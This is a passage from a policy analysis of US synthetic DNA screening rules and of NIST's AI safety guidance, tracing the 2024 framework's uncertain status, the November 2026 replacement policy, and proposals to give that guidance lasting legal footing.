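The framework placed the duty on buyers: from 26 April 2025, scientists with federal life-sciences funding were to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it in a laboratory, only from companies that followed the framework. Suppliers could ignore the framework, but they would lose those customers. That would have been a large loss, since roughly three-quarters of US customers for synthetic DNA are federally funded, by one estimate in *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*.

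OSTP planned two stages of screening. In the first, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*, suppliers would compare stretches of at least 200 nucleotides, the units of DNA and RNA, with sequences from organisms and toxins already on federal control lists. In the second, from 13 October 2026, they would check stretches as short as 50 nucleotides, also screen for sequences known to cause harm that are not on the control lists, and watch for small orders that someone could join together.

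The framework's weakness was that it relied on suppliers to declare their own compliance, on their websites or when a customer asked. They could use any screening software. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security told them in its guide to apply NIST standards "where available", but NIST had not finished any. Biden had asked NIST for specifications and ways to assess compliance, and DHS for methods to stress-test screening systems. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* states that neither agency had produced them when Trump revoked the order. In October 2024, however, the White House had listed an initial DHS testing framework among its achievements, so DHS may have written a first version that suppliers could not yet use.

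A supplier with poor software could therefore sign the same declaration as one with good software, and a university had no easy way to tell them apart.

### Eighteen months without a settled rule

Trump's revocation of Executive Order 14110 in January 2025 did not cancel the framework, but Mehta and Hopkins write that it called the framework's standing into question. Little suggests that anyone in the new administration objected to screening itself. The framework was vulnerable because Biden had asked for it in an order on AI.

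The text was still unchanged on the starting date, 26 April 2025. On 5 May, Trump signed Executive Order 14292, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*. The order gave OSTP 90 days to revise or replace the framework and called for stronger enforcement. It also aimed to extend screening to research without federal funding, which accounts for an estimated 25% of US work on human pathogens.

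OSTP had not issued a replacement when the 90 days ended on 3 August 2025. In June, *Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening elements of EO 14292* (Mackelprang, 2025) had set out detailed recommendations from EBRC, an engineering biology research consortium. EBRC wanted grantees to buy only from suppliers that had passed an outside assessment of their basic screening ability by 1 January 2026, a date that has also passed.

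During the wait, the HHS web page for the framework, ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, carried a notice that agencies would revise or replace the document and that HHS would update the page when a new one was available. The notice included no instructions on whether laboratories should follow the old text in the meantime. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Understanding and Implementing Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Policies in the US* continued to explain the framework to suppliers and manufacturers.

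The confusion lasted well into 2026. According to Mehta and Hopkins, the replacement was still pending in March. In a June letter to OSTP, the Office of Senator Jon Ossoff (2026) asked whether the government was considering tighter standards and what further powers it needed from Congress. The letter cited a web archive's copy of the framework from 16 January 2025, four days before Trump took office. Legis1, a site that follows Congress, reported that in July the Congressional Research Service could not determine whether OSTP had replaced the framework.

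Specialists also got the legal history wrong. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* says that Executive Order 14292 revoked Biden's AI order, but Trump had already revoked it in January with Executive Order 14148. Legis1 wrongly attributes Executive Order 14292 to Biden. A compliance officer who relied on either source would misunderstand why the framework's status was in doubt.

The framework's second stage was due on 13 October 2026, seventeen months after the president had ordered the framework replaced. Suppliers had to decide by that date whether to pay for more sensitive screening, but the replacement came 23 days after the deadline.

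### The November 2026 policy

The White House issued the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening (NSTM-6) on 5 November 2026. It was 15 months late, according to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, an analysis by NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats. The policy replaces the 2024 framework, according to both NTI's analysis and *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a summary by CITI Program, a company that trains research staff.

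The new policy keeps Biden's basic method, which is to put conditions on federal research money, and adds the verification that the framework lacked:

| | 2024 framework, first stage | 2024 framework, second stage | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 26 April 2025 | 13 October 2026 | In phases, with full force in October 2027 |
| Who must buy from approved suppliers | Recipients of federal life-sciences funding | The same | The same, including subrecipients |
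| Shortest sequence to screen | 200 nucleotides | 50 nucleotides | 50 nucleotides |
| Evidence that screening works | Supplier's own declaration | Supplier's own declaration | NIST verifies the screener |
| Supplier's records | At least 3 years | At least 3 years | At least 8 years |
| Benchtop machines | Maker checks the buyer | Maker checks the buyer | New machines also refuse jobs that a verified screener has not authorized, with limited offline use |

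Under the policy, NIST writes the standards and maintains both the list of dangerous sequences and the algorithm for identifying them. HHS turned down requests for an official database in 2010 because it was not technically feasible at the time. NIST will also run red-team tests on screeners and suppliers to see what gets through. HHS, working with the Department of Agriculture, will publish a list of approved companies, called Adherent Suppliers. Verified screeners will report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI.

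The penalties are also much clearer. A recipient that breaks the rules can immediately lose its funding and become ineligible for federal money for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. The policy also ties compliance to payment decisions under the False Claims Act, the law against defrauding the government, so a university that wrongly certifies its compliance could be sued.

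These duties take effect gradually over 340 days. If the university vaccine laboratory orders DNA in December 2026, the 2024 framework will no longer apply, and the new purchasing requirement will not yet be in effect. The 2023 HHS guidance will still be available, because the policy supersedes the relevant parts of it only after full implementation, but that guidance is voluntary. The laboratory should check the terms of its grant, continue to use a supplier that screens, and find out whether that supplier intends to qualify for the new list. If it buys from an unlisted company in November 2027, it could risk its university's funding.

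Experts mostly welcomed the policy. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese newspaper's account of coverage in *Science*, quotes Drew Endy of Stanford calling the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress. Kevin Esvelt of MIT also approved, but criticized some vague wording and the exclusion of sequences shorter than 50 nucleotides, since a customer could spread orders across several suppliers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins objected that the policy covers only newly sold benchtop machines, leaving the many already in use open to misuse. The government encourages but does not require manufacturers to buy back existing machines or offer trade-ins.

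The biggest gap is that only federally funded buyers have to comply. Federal grantees may be three-quarters of the market, but someone planning an attack can use private money and look for a supplier that sells only to privately funded customers. Such a supplier has little reason to pay for screening. NTI notes that companies with both kinds of customer may screen everyone, though nothing requires it. The policy expresses hope that its approach will spread to all orders but includes no mechanism to ensure this. Trump's 2025 order was meant to lead to coverage of research without federal funding, which this policy does not provide.

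NIST may also lack the capacity to carry out its role. The agency has to produce standards, a sequence list and a testing program within a year, but its duties under the policy are "subject to the availability of funding". Endy told *Science* that the funding was uncertain. If NIST falls behind, HHS will have few verified suppliers to list, and laboratories may have trouble buying what they need by the deadline.

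### What the two documents did to people who relied on them

When DHS closed the CWMD Office, no laboratory or company had to change what it was doing. The office's report had no compliance date, and no grant appears to have depended on it. But people who wanted a current federal judgment on how much AI helps with CBRN attacks lost a source for one. An evaluator in December 2026 can cite DHS's April 2024 assessment or the methods for testing chemical and biological misuse in the unfinished AI 800-1, but neither shows whether the government thinks the risk has grown.

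The screening framework had set a date for suppliers and universities to prepare for. Eurofins Genomics Blue Heron, a DNA supplier, publicly attested that it complied with the framework "according to the October 2023 Executive Order 14110". Rutgers University told its scientists to ask their funding agencies which suppliers they could use, and its instructions included the wider definition of dangerous sequences due in October 2026. After May 2025, both were following a framework that the government intended to replace, and they could not know how much of their work would count under the next one.

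The delay put careful companies at a disadvantage. A supplier that upgraded its screening early paid for it throughout the wait, while a competitor that did nothing saved the money and faced no clear penalty. The White House acknowledges in the preamble to the 2026 policy that responsible firms have had to compete against companies that skip safeguards. It could have reduced that disadvantage with a one-page notice stating whether the 2024 requirements applied in the meantime.

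The limited continuity came largely from industry. In September 2024 the IGSC published a new version of its screening protocol, aligned with the framework and the 2023 HHS guidance. Its members agreed to keep the results of every sequence check for at least eight years, compared with three under the framework. Because the agreement is private, Trump's revocation of an order could not change it. It also covers members outside the United States, such as the Chinese company BGI. But membership is voluntary, and Mehta and Hopkins found that smaller suppliers screened inconsistently.

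NIST also continued its work on screening, updating its program page, *Biosecurity for Synthetic Nucleic Acid Sequences*, on 3 August 2026, three months before the new policy gave the agency a much larger role. That role is close to what Biden asked of NIST in 2023, which was to develop specifications, rules for managing databases of dangerous sequences, and a way to check compliance. If OSTP had confirmed those tasks in August 2025, NIST would have had another 15 months to complete them.

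### Where federal work on AI and biological threats sits now

Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 makes three recommendations in a short section on biosecurity. Institutions that receive federal research money should be required to use suppliers of synthetic nucleic acids with strong screening and customer checks, and the government should enforce this instead of relying on suppliers' declarations. OSTP should bring government and industry together to help suppliers share data about potentially malicious customers. NIST's AI center, then called CAISI, should build and maintain national security tests of AI models with other agencies and research institutions.

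The November 2026 policy carries out the first recommendation, at least on paper. The second looks unfinished, because NTI describes a system in which screeners and suppliers report to the government, but a supplier that refuses a suspicious customer also needs a way to warn other suppliers about that customer. On the third, the center had a task force for biological, chemical and cyber tests by early 2026, but the center reportedly stopped publishing reports on individual models that June.

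The administration also addressed AI in a July 2026 policy on high-risk biological research. According to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026), the director of the National Institutes of Health summarized the policy in three principles: some research is too risky to pursue, everyone in biomedical research must assess and monitor risks, and researchers, institutions and funders are accountable for reporting them. Unlike the screening policy, which governs what scientists buy, this policy governs how they conduct research.

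Responsibility is therefore spread across several agencies. OSTP sets policy, NIST tests screeners, HHS and the Department of Agriculture list suppliers, the FBI receives reports, and NIST's AI center tests models. No agency appears to have taken over the public task Biden gave DHS of assessing the CBRN threat from AI as a whole and recommending what to do about it. Outsiders have tried to do this instead. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), a Harvard report from August, covers general-purpose models, specialized biological AI tools, biological data and DNA screening together, and proposes legislation. The report can inform Congress, but unlike a federal assessment, it does not commit any agency to a position.

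The main remaining decision on screening is whether Congress should require it by statute. The 2026 policy requires a review at least every four years, and because it is an executive document, a future president can rewrite or withdraw it. A statute could cover private buyers and would be harder to undo. Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced a bill in January 2026 (S. 3741) that would require screening across the private market, and the House has its own bipartisan bill (H.R. 10197). The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) argued for legislation by noting that Biden's and Trump's orders and the Action Plan all support screening.

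The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI also want Congress to require screening of DNA orders. They signed an open letter asking for this in June 2026, together with Nobel laureates, national security experts and leaders of DNA manufacturers, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The AI companies have an interest in such a law because it would put the duty on another industry and could ease the pressure to restrict their models, but the DNA manufacturers whose leaders signed would bear the cost.

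NTI wants Congress to merge the two bills and have Commerce write binding rules within a year of enactment. It also wants NIST to test screeners against AI-designed sequences. Software that looks for close matches to known sequences may miss a new design with the same harmful function. NTI hopes for a law early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027. Any bill that the current Congress has not passed by then will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

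## Whether guidance exposed to politics can be a stable baseline

Biden and Trump both wanted suppliers to screen orders for synthetic DNA, but the status of the federal guidance on how to do it was unsettled for eighteen months. Laboratories can therefore be unsure which document to follow even when presidents agree about the danger. Whether a document will remain a stable baseline also depends on how the government handles it after publication.

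### Five tests of stability

A baseline is stable if someone who cites it today can still use the citation several years later, whoever is president. Five things have to be true:

1. The text stays available. Anyone can get the exact wording from the issuer or a permanent archive.
2. Versions are fixed and dated. A new edition gets its own number or date, and the issuer leaves the old one as it was.
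3. Someone maintains it. An office has the task, the staff and the money to correct errors and bring out new editions.
4. Its official standing is clear. The issuer states, with a date, whether the text is a draft, adopted, under revision, replaced or withdrawn.
5. Changes follow evidence. When the wording changes, the issuer can point to research, experience or technical comments that justify the change.

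A withdrawn document can have clear standing, provided the agency announces the withdrawal. An agency can also maintain a document while keeping each version fixed, if it publishes every revision as a separate edition. *A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards Development* (Lane, 2026), a report for NIST, cites both the 2024 and 2025 editions of the agency's plan for international work on AI standards. Readers can tell them apart because NIST added "e2025" to the number of the later edition.

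The table applies the tests to the main documents, using the latest dated evidence up to 5 December 2026. The scores are judgments. "Untested" means the issuer does not appear to have changed the text since releasing it.

| Document | Available | Fixed version | Maintained | Clear standing | Changes follow evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 (2023) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | No, judging by the planned revision |
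| Generative AI Profile, AI 600-1 (2024) | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Untested |
| Secure development guide, SP 800-218A (2024) | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Untested |
| Misuse guidance, AI 800-1, second draft (January 2025) | Yes | Yes | No | No | Mostly |
| Statistics for benchmarks, AI 800-3 (2026) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Untested |
| Uplift evaluation, SP 2400-801, first draft (November 2026) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Untested |
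| DHS report on CBRN threats (2024) | Partly | Yes | No | No | Untested |
| DNA-screening framework (2024) | Partly | Yes | No | Only since November 2026 | Partly |
| DNA-screening policy (November 2026) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Untested |

Every document has a fixed version, which takes an agency almost no effort to provide. Most fall short on maintenance and clear standing. NIST still has staff who could revise its finished guides from 2024, but there is no sign of new editions. DHS has closed the office that wrote its report. SP 2400-801 is plainly a draft, but NIST has not explained how it relates to AI 800-1.

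The changes to AI 800-1 had a stronger basis in evidence than the instruction to revise the AI Risk Management Framework, though the two otherwise look alike. Most of the changes between the two drafts of AI 800-1 followed technical comments, though some of the commenters had a commercial interest in softer guidance. The instruction to revise the Framework is in the part of Trump's Action Plan about free speech and American values. An elected government may pursue that aim, but the aim is not evidence about which risks are real.

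AI 800-3 and the new screening policy pass every test available so far, but both are less than a year old and neither has been through a change of president.

### The case for relying on the guidance

The first argument is that the guidance is voluntary, so companies' reasons for following it do not depend on an executive order. A company adopts a test method because it expects the method to work, or because customers and courts expect it to have used one. For example, the distinction in AI 800-3 between benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy would still be sound if NIST withdrew the document. NIST also lists presidential orders as only one source of its AI work, along with acts of Congress, the needs of US industry and its own experience.

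SIIA, the software trade association, supports NIST's role on similar grounds. In a statement in *Future of AI Innovation* (2026), from Senator Todd Young's office, SIIA describes NIST as uniquely positioned to develop guidance and benchmarks, partly because of its expertise in assessing national security risks. SIIA also says that NIST lacks resources. SIIA's members prefer voluntary guidance to regulation, so its support for NIST as an adviser may not extend to laws that cite NIST.

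The weakness of the argument is that a good method gives each company a reason to use it but doesn't ensure that they all use the same one, as a baseline requires. Government backing helps people converge on one document, and a new president can withdraw that backing.

Supporters can answer that once companies have converged on a text, trained staff and written contracts around it, they have reasons to keep it whatever happens in Washington. This is plausible for the AI Risk Management Framework, which states have written into law, but much less so for AI 800-1, which NIST had not finished when the administration changed.

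A second argument is that the main concerns outlasted the change of administration. In June 2025, Lutnick kept cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons on the center's list of concerns. Seven weeks later, in the Action Plan, Trump gave the center the lead in evaluating national security risks from frontier models. According to *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), a House Science Committee background paper for a hearing, those risks include radiological and nuclear weapons, which Lutnick had not named. The committee approved a bill on technical standards for DNA screening in 2024, under Biden, and again in 2025, under Trump.

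Pressure from both parties continued in autumn 2026, when Democratic Senator Maria Cantwell and Republican Senator Mike Rounds wrote to the head of Trump's AI task force and to his science adviser. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach* summarizes their letter as a call for a comprehensive approach to AI safety and the growing cyber threats from AI.

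Even loss of human control, which Lutnick left off his list, has partly returned. The Action Plan recommends that the center and two research agencies prioritize keeping AI systems under human control. In June 2026 the House Science Committee voted to have the center assess trends in AI systems that do AI research autonomously, according to its *Full Committee Markup*.

This is good evidence that a future administration will care about the same dangers, so a developer can use it to decide which risks to test for. But the developer still needs a document that specifies which test to use and what result is good enough. DHS produced no second edition of its CBRN report, although both administrations worried about CBRN attacks.

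### The case against relying on it

Nobody seems to have set out the whole case against relying on these documents, but some writers have argued parts of it. One part is that guidance goes out of date. Lane writes that work on AI standards is still at an early stage and will often lag behind deployment, particularly for generative AI. She means formal standards, which committees keep under review. The problem is worse for a draft that nobody is revising. The second draft of AI 800-1 is almost 23 months old, and its advice on monitoring does not cover AI agents.

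The best reply is that methods age more slowly than findings. The design of an uplift study, for example, works for any generation of models, while the statement in AI 600-1 that models gave little help with biological attacks applies only to the models it described. A knowledgeable reader can keep the methods and discard the outdated findings, but many organizations turn to government guidance because they lack the expertise to tell which is which.

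Critics also object that agencies don't state a document's status, a problem that the law firm Crowell & Moring raised for federal contractors after the revocations. Readers then have to guess, and careful organizations tend to make the more expensive guess. But if Commerce had demanded an immediate decision on AI 800-1 in February 2025, NIST might well have withdrawn it. The lack of a decision kept the text available but left its authority in doubt.

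The center's priorities have also changed, and it has had three names in three years. Terrill (2026), in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*, reports that some experts consider the government's new term more aspirational than accurate. Defenders can point out that NIST left its earlier publications unaltered, so a new name mostly makes searches take longer.

A change of priorities, such as the one Carvao saw in the 2025 renaming, does more damage. An administration decides which documents staff work on, so it can let one become outdated without withdrawing it. Elections are supposed to change what agencies do, as defenders might reply, but this supports the critics' point that nobody can count on an administration to finish its predecessor's drafts.

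On balance, organizations can rely on a fixed text about method, but not on guidance that depends on the government's continuing opinion, such as how serious a threat is or what counts as reasonable conduct.

### How the Cybersecurity Framework became permanent

NIST's Cybersecurity Framework is a useful check on both cases because it began much as the AI guidance did. In Executive Order 13636, signed on 12 February 2013, President Barack Obama directed NIST to develop a voluntary framework for reducing cyber risks to critical infrastructure. NIST published version 1.0 exactly a year later. It divided cybersecurity work into five functions (identify, protect, detect, respond and recover) and referred readers to existing standards for the details.

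Congress gave this work a basis in law in the Cybersecurity Enhancement Act, which Obama signed in December 2014. The Act directs NIST to support, on an ongoing basis, a voluntary, industry-led set of standards and practices for reducing cyber risks to critical infrastructure. This closely describes the framework, though the Act does not name it.

In May 2017, Trump signed Executive Order 13800, which required every agency head to use NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, "or any successor document", to manage the agency's cyber risk. NIST published version 1.1 in 2018, under Trump, and version 2.0 in 2024, under Biden.

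AI 800-1 lacked several things that helped the Cybersecurity Framework, including time. Obama signed the order behind the framework with almost four years left in office, so companies had nearly three years to adopt the finished version before the government changed. Biden signed his order with less than 15 months left, and the second draft of AI 800-1 was only five days old when Trump revoked that order.

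The 2017 order also shows why it matters that guidance is finished. Trump could tell agencies to use the framework because a final text existed. AI 800-1 was still unfinished in 2025, so an official who wanted agencies to use it would first have had to get NIST to complete it.

By then, Congress had given NIST a continuing task that matched the framework, whereas no statute requires guidance on misuse. The framework's users also included companies that had organized their security programs around it and would have objected if NIST had dropped it. By contrast, many commenters on AI 800-1 wanted it to be less demanding.

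The politics were also easier, because protecting power stations and government networks from intruders did not divide the parties. AI 800-1 dealt with security as well, but it came from an institute with "safety" in its name, under an order that Trump had promised to repeal.

The framework's history partly supports the optimists, since it shows that a document ordered by one president can gain force under a successor from the other party. But it also supports the skeptics, because the framework did not rely on technical merit alone. Congress passed a statute supporting it within a year of its publication, and an executive order made it compulsory for agencies less than four years after publication.

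One success cannot show which of these conditions was essential. The AI Risk Management Framework is a useful second case because it meets most of them. NIST finished it two years before the change of government, Congress had asked for it, and it has many users. It has survived, but NIST is revising it on political instructions. Conditions like these seem to keep a document from being withdrawn, but not from being reworded. The Cybersecurity Framework may have avoided that kind of edit because it contained little that a new president disliked.

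Cybersecurity also provides faster feedback. Companies suffer intrusions often, so they can learn whether a recommended practice helps and tell NIST. AI-assisted biological attacks are too rare, if they happen at all, to provide the same feedback. Guidance on them has to rely on experiments and expert judgment, which makes it harder to show that a revision follows the evidence and easier to present a political change as a technical one.

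### Remedies and what they cost

#### Citing an archived version

The simplest remedy is to cite the exact version of the guidance and keep a copy. A testing contract could require the records listed under Objective 4 of "NIST AI 800-1 2pd, January 2025" and attach those pages. The parties need nobody's permission to do this, and they would keep the same text and the same agreement if the guidance were later revised or withdrawn.

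Users who freeze a version of the guidance have to maintain it themselves. A contract can provide for a yearly review, but a legislature has to vote again to adopt NIST's improvements. Users may also freeze different versions, such as the two drafts of AI 800-1, which differ on thresholds. Anyone who claims to follow the guidance therefore has to give the date of the version.

#### Giving the center a basis in law

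In June 2026 FedScoop noted that the center still lacked formal authorization from Congress, though members had tried to provide it. In 2024 a House committee approved a bill to authorize a similar center, and MeriTalk reports that a Senate committee approved a version of the present Senate bill by voice vote. NOTUS's *Republicans and Democrats Hope for a Crumb of AI Legislation* describes a last attempt to make the institute permanent before Trump took office. The attempt failed, and Lutnick was free to rewrite the institute's tasks six months later.

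Four proposals in 2026 would write the center into law:

| Proposal | Name for the center | Last known step |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act, S. 3952 | Center for Artificial Intelligence Standards and Innovation | Introduced and sent to committee, 26 February |
| American Leadership in AI Act | Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Bill text dated 21 April |
| Great American Artificial Intelligence Act | Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Discussion draft, 2 June |
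| AI Security and Innovation Act, H.R. 9363 | Center for AI Security and Innovation | House committee approved it 29–0, 25 June |

As of early December 2026, none of them appears to have become law. Like the DNA-screening bills, they will lapse if the current Congress does not pass them. All four texts predate the center's current name, so none uses it.

The *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) has gone furthest. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it on 18 June with one Democratic and three Republican cosponsors. Under the House text of 16 June, the center would be legally required to seek to reduce the risk of AI misuse, to help develop voluntary guidelines on testing AI systems, and to publish them. It would also set up voluntary testing agreements covering cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. These provisions would supply the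 specific legal task that AI 800-1 lacked.

The bill would do less for the center's independence and openness. The director would have no fixed term, so a commerce secretary could still dismiss one within days. The director would have to consult AI developers before publishing guidelines, but not outside evaluators or the public. Publishing the results of model tests would be optional, so the pause that officials reportedly ordered in June 2026 would remain lawful. Information from companies would stay confidential unless they agreed to release it.

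Congress would also let the center define the "covered frontier systems" that fall under the testing provisions. The center would publish the definition within 180 days and update it when the director thinks fit. That makes sense for a fast-moving technology, but a lawmaker who wanted to cite a fixed definition would need to copy a dated version.

The text of 16 June also sets the center's section to expire five years after enactment. If Trump signed the bill in December 2026, the section would protect the center through the change of president in January 2029 but expire in December 2031, before the next term ended. The committee later adopted a substitute that it said made conforming and technical changes, so the expiry date probably remained.

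The most obvious cost is money. According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), the bill would authorize $20 million a year, double the center's current budget, for six years. Obernolte called that insufficient and proposed $100 million a year, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right figure. In *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at Full Committee Markup*, Babin suggested that the center might need more than the amendments proposed. Even if the bill passed, Congress would still have to appropriate the funds each year.

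The U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) has a different design. Two Republicans and two Democrats introduced the bill, which would write the center into the law that governs NIST and give it 17 functions. These include work on synthetic content, which Lutnick had left off his list, and on safeguards against the use of AI for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. A long list protects more subjects from a new secretary's preferences. But the functions also include listing occupations that need training, and a center with a small budget could satisfy much of the law without working on dangerous capabilities.

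The two broader House proposals are politically harder to support because they combine the center with other AI measures. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), drafted by Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, would give the center a legal basis and limit state AI laws. Kelley (2026), in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, reports that the limits would last three years. Members who want the center but oppose overriding the states would have to accept both or reject both. The *American Leadership in AI Act* (2026), by the California Democrat Ted Lieu, also combines the center with many other AI measures. The unanimous committee vote on H.R. 9363 suggests that a separate bill is easier to support.

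Obernolte has also proposed regulating developers directly. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which would require independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk. If Congress passed the bill, auditors would need common methods. NIST's measurement guidance would then gain users with a strong reason to keep it current, but companies would also have more reason to lobby over its wording.

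A statute would improve maintenance of the guidance and make the center harder to abolish. But it would not ensure that changes are based on evidence, as the planned edit of the AI Risk Management Framework shows. Congress could make this more likely by requiring NIST to publish a reason for every substantive change.

#### Moving content to standards bodies

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has one member body from each participating country and develops AI standards jointly with its electrical counterpart, the IEC. A standard here is a document that a recognized body has approved by consensus, and no president can revoke it. ISO numbers and dates each edition and reviews its standards at least every five years. Under the Senate bill, the center could contribute its practices to such bodies.

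Developing a standard by consensus commonly takes about three years from proposal to publication, and AI models can change several times in that period. ISO also sells most of its standards, so small companies and members of the public may not be able to read a text that a law requires them to follow.

The subject matter is a further difficulty. Lane cites NIST's finding that relatively few projects in the main ISO/IEC committee on AI had concerned measurement, and that none had covered monitoring deployed systems' effects on society. She adds that no shared method exists for measuring whether AI standards achieve aims such as trust and innovation. Such a committee would be well suited to statistical methods and vocabulary, but not to detailed tests for weapons-related capabilities, because governments will not want to share those tests with every member country.

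Switching to an ISO standard would not remove politics either. Lutnick told the center to work for American dominance of international AI standards, and Lane warns that governments can use technical standards to keep foreign products out. An ISO standard depends less on any one government, but several governments have reasons to influence it.

#### Relying on industry or international documents

Industry groups can move faster. DNA suppliers kept their own screening agreement in force while the federal framework was in doubt, and the Frontier Model Forum could maintain a common method for testing AI models. Its members know the systems well, but they also pay for the tests, and strict tests could delay their own products. Outside evaluators would need a substantial role in writing the method, and even then a small firm or a foreign developer might see it as rules written by its competitors.

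Agreements among governments reduce that conflict of interest. The international network of AI institutes has published testing practices that do not depend on American approval alone, and the other nine members could continue if the United States left. However, such agreements are more general, because ten governments with different laws will agree more easily on how to report a benchmark score than on when a company should withhold a model.

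#### Putting an expiry date on drafts

NIST could fix part of the problem by giving every draft an expiry date, which would take little money and no action by Congress or ISO. Drafts at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops technical standards for the internet, lapse after six months unless someone renews or replaces them. If NIST allowed two years, it would have to decide by January 2027 whether to finish, renew or drop the second draft of AI 800-1.

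An administration could then end a document by letting the deadline pass. But it can already leave a draft unfinished indefinitely, and if the draft lapsed on a known date, companies and evaluators would at least know to stop waiting for a final version.
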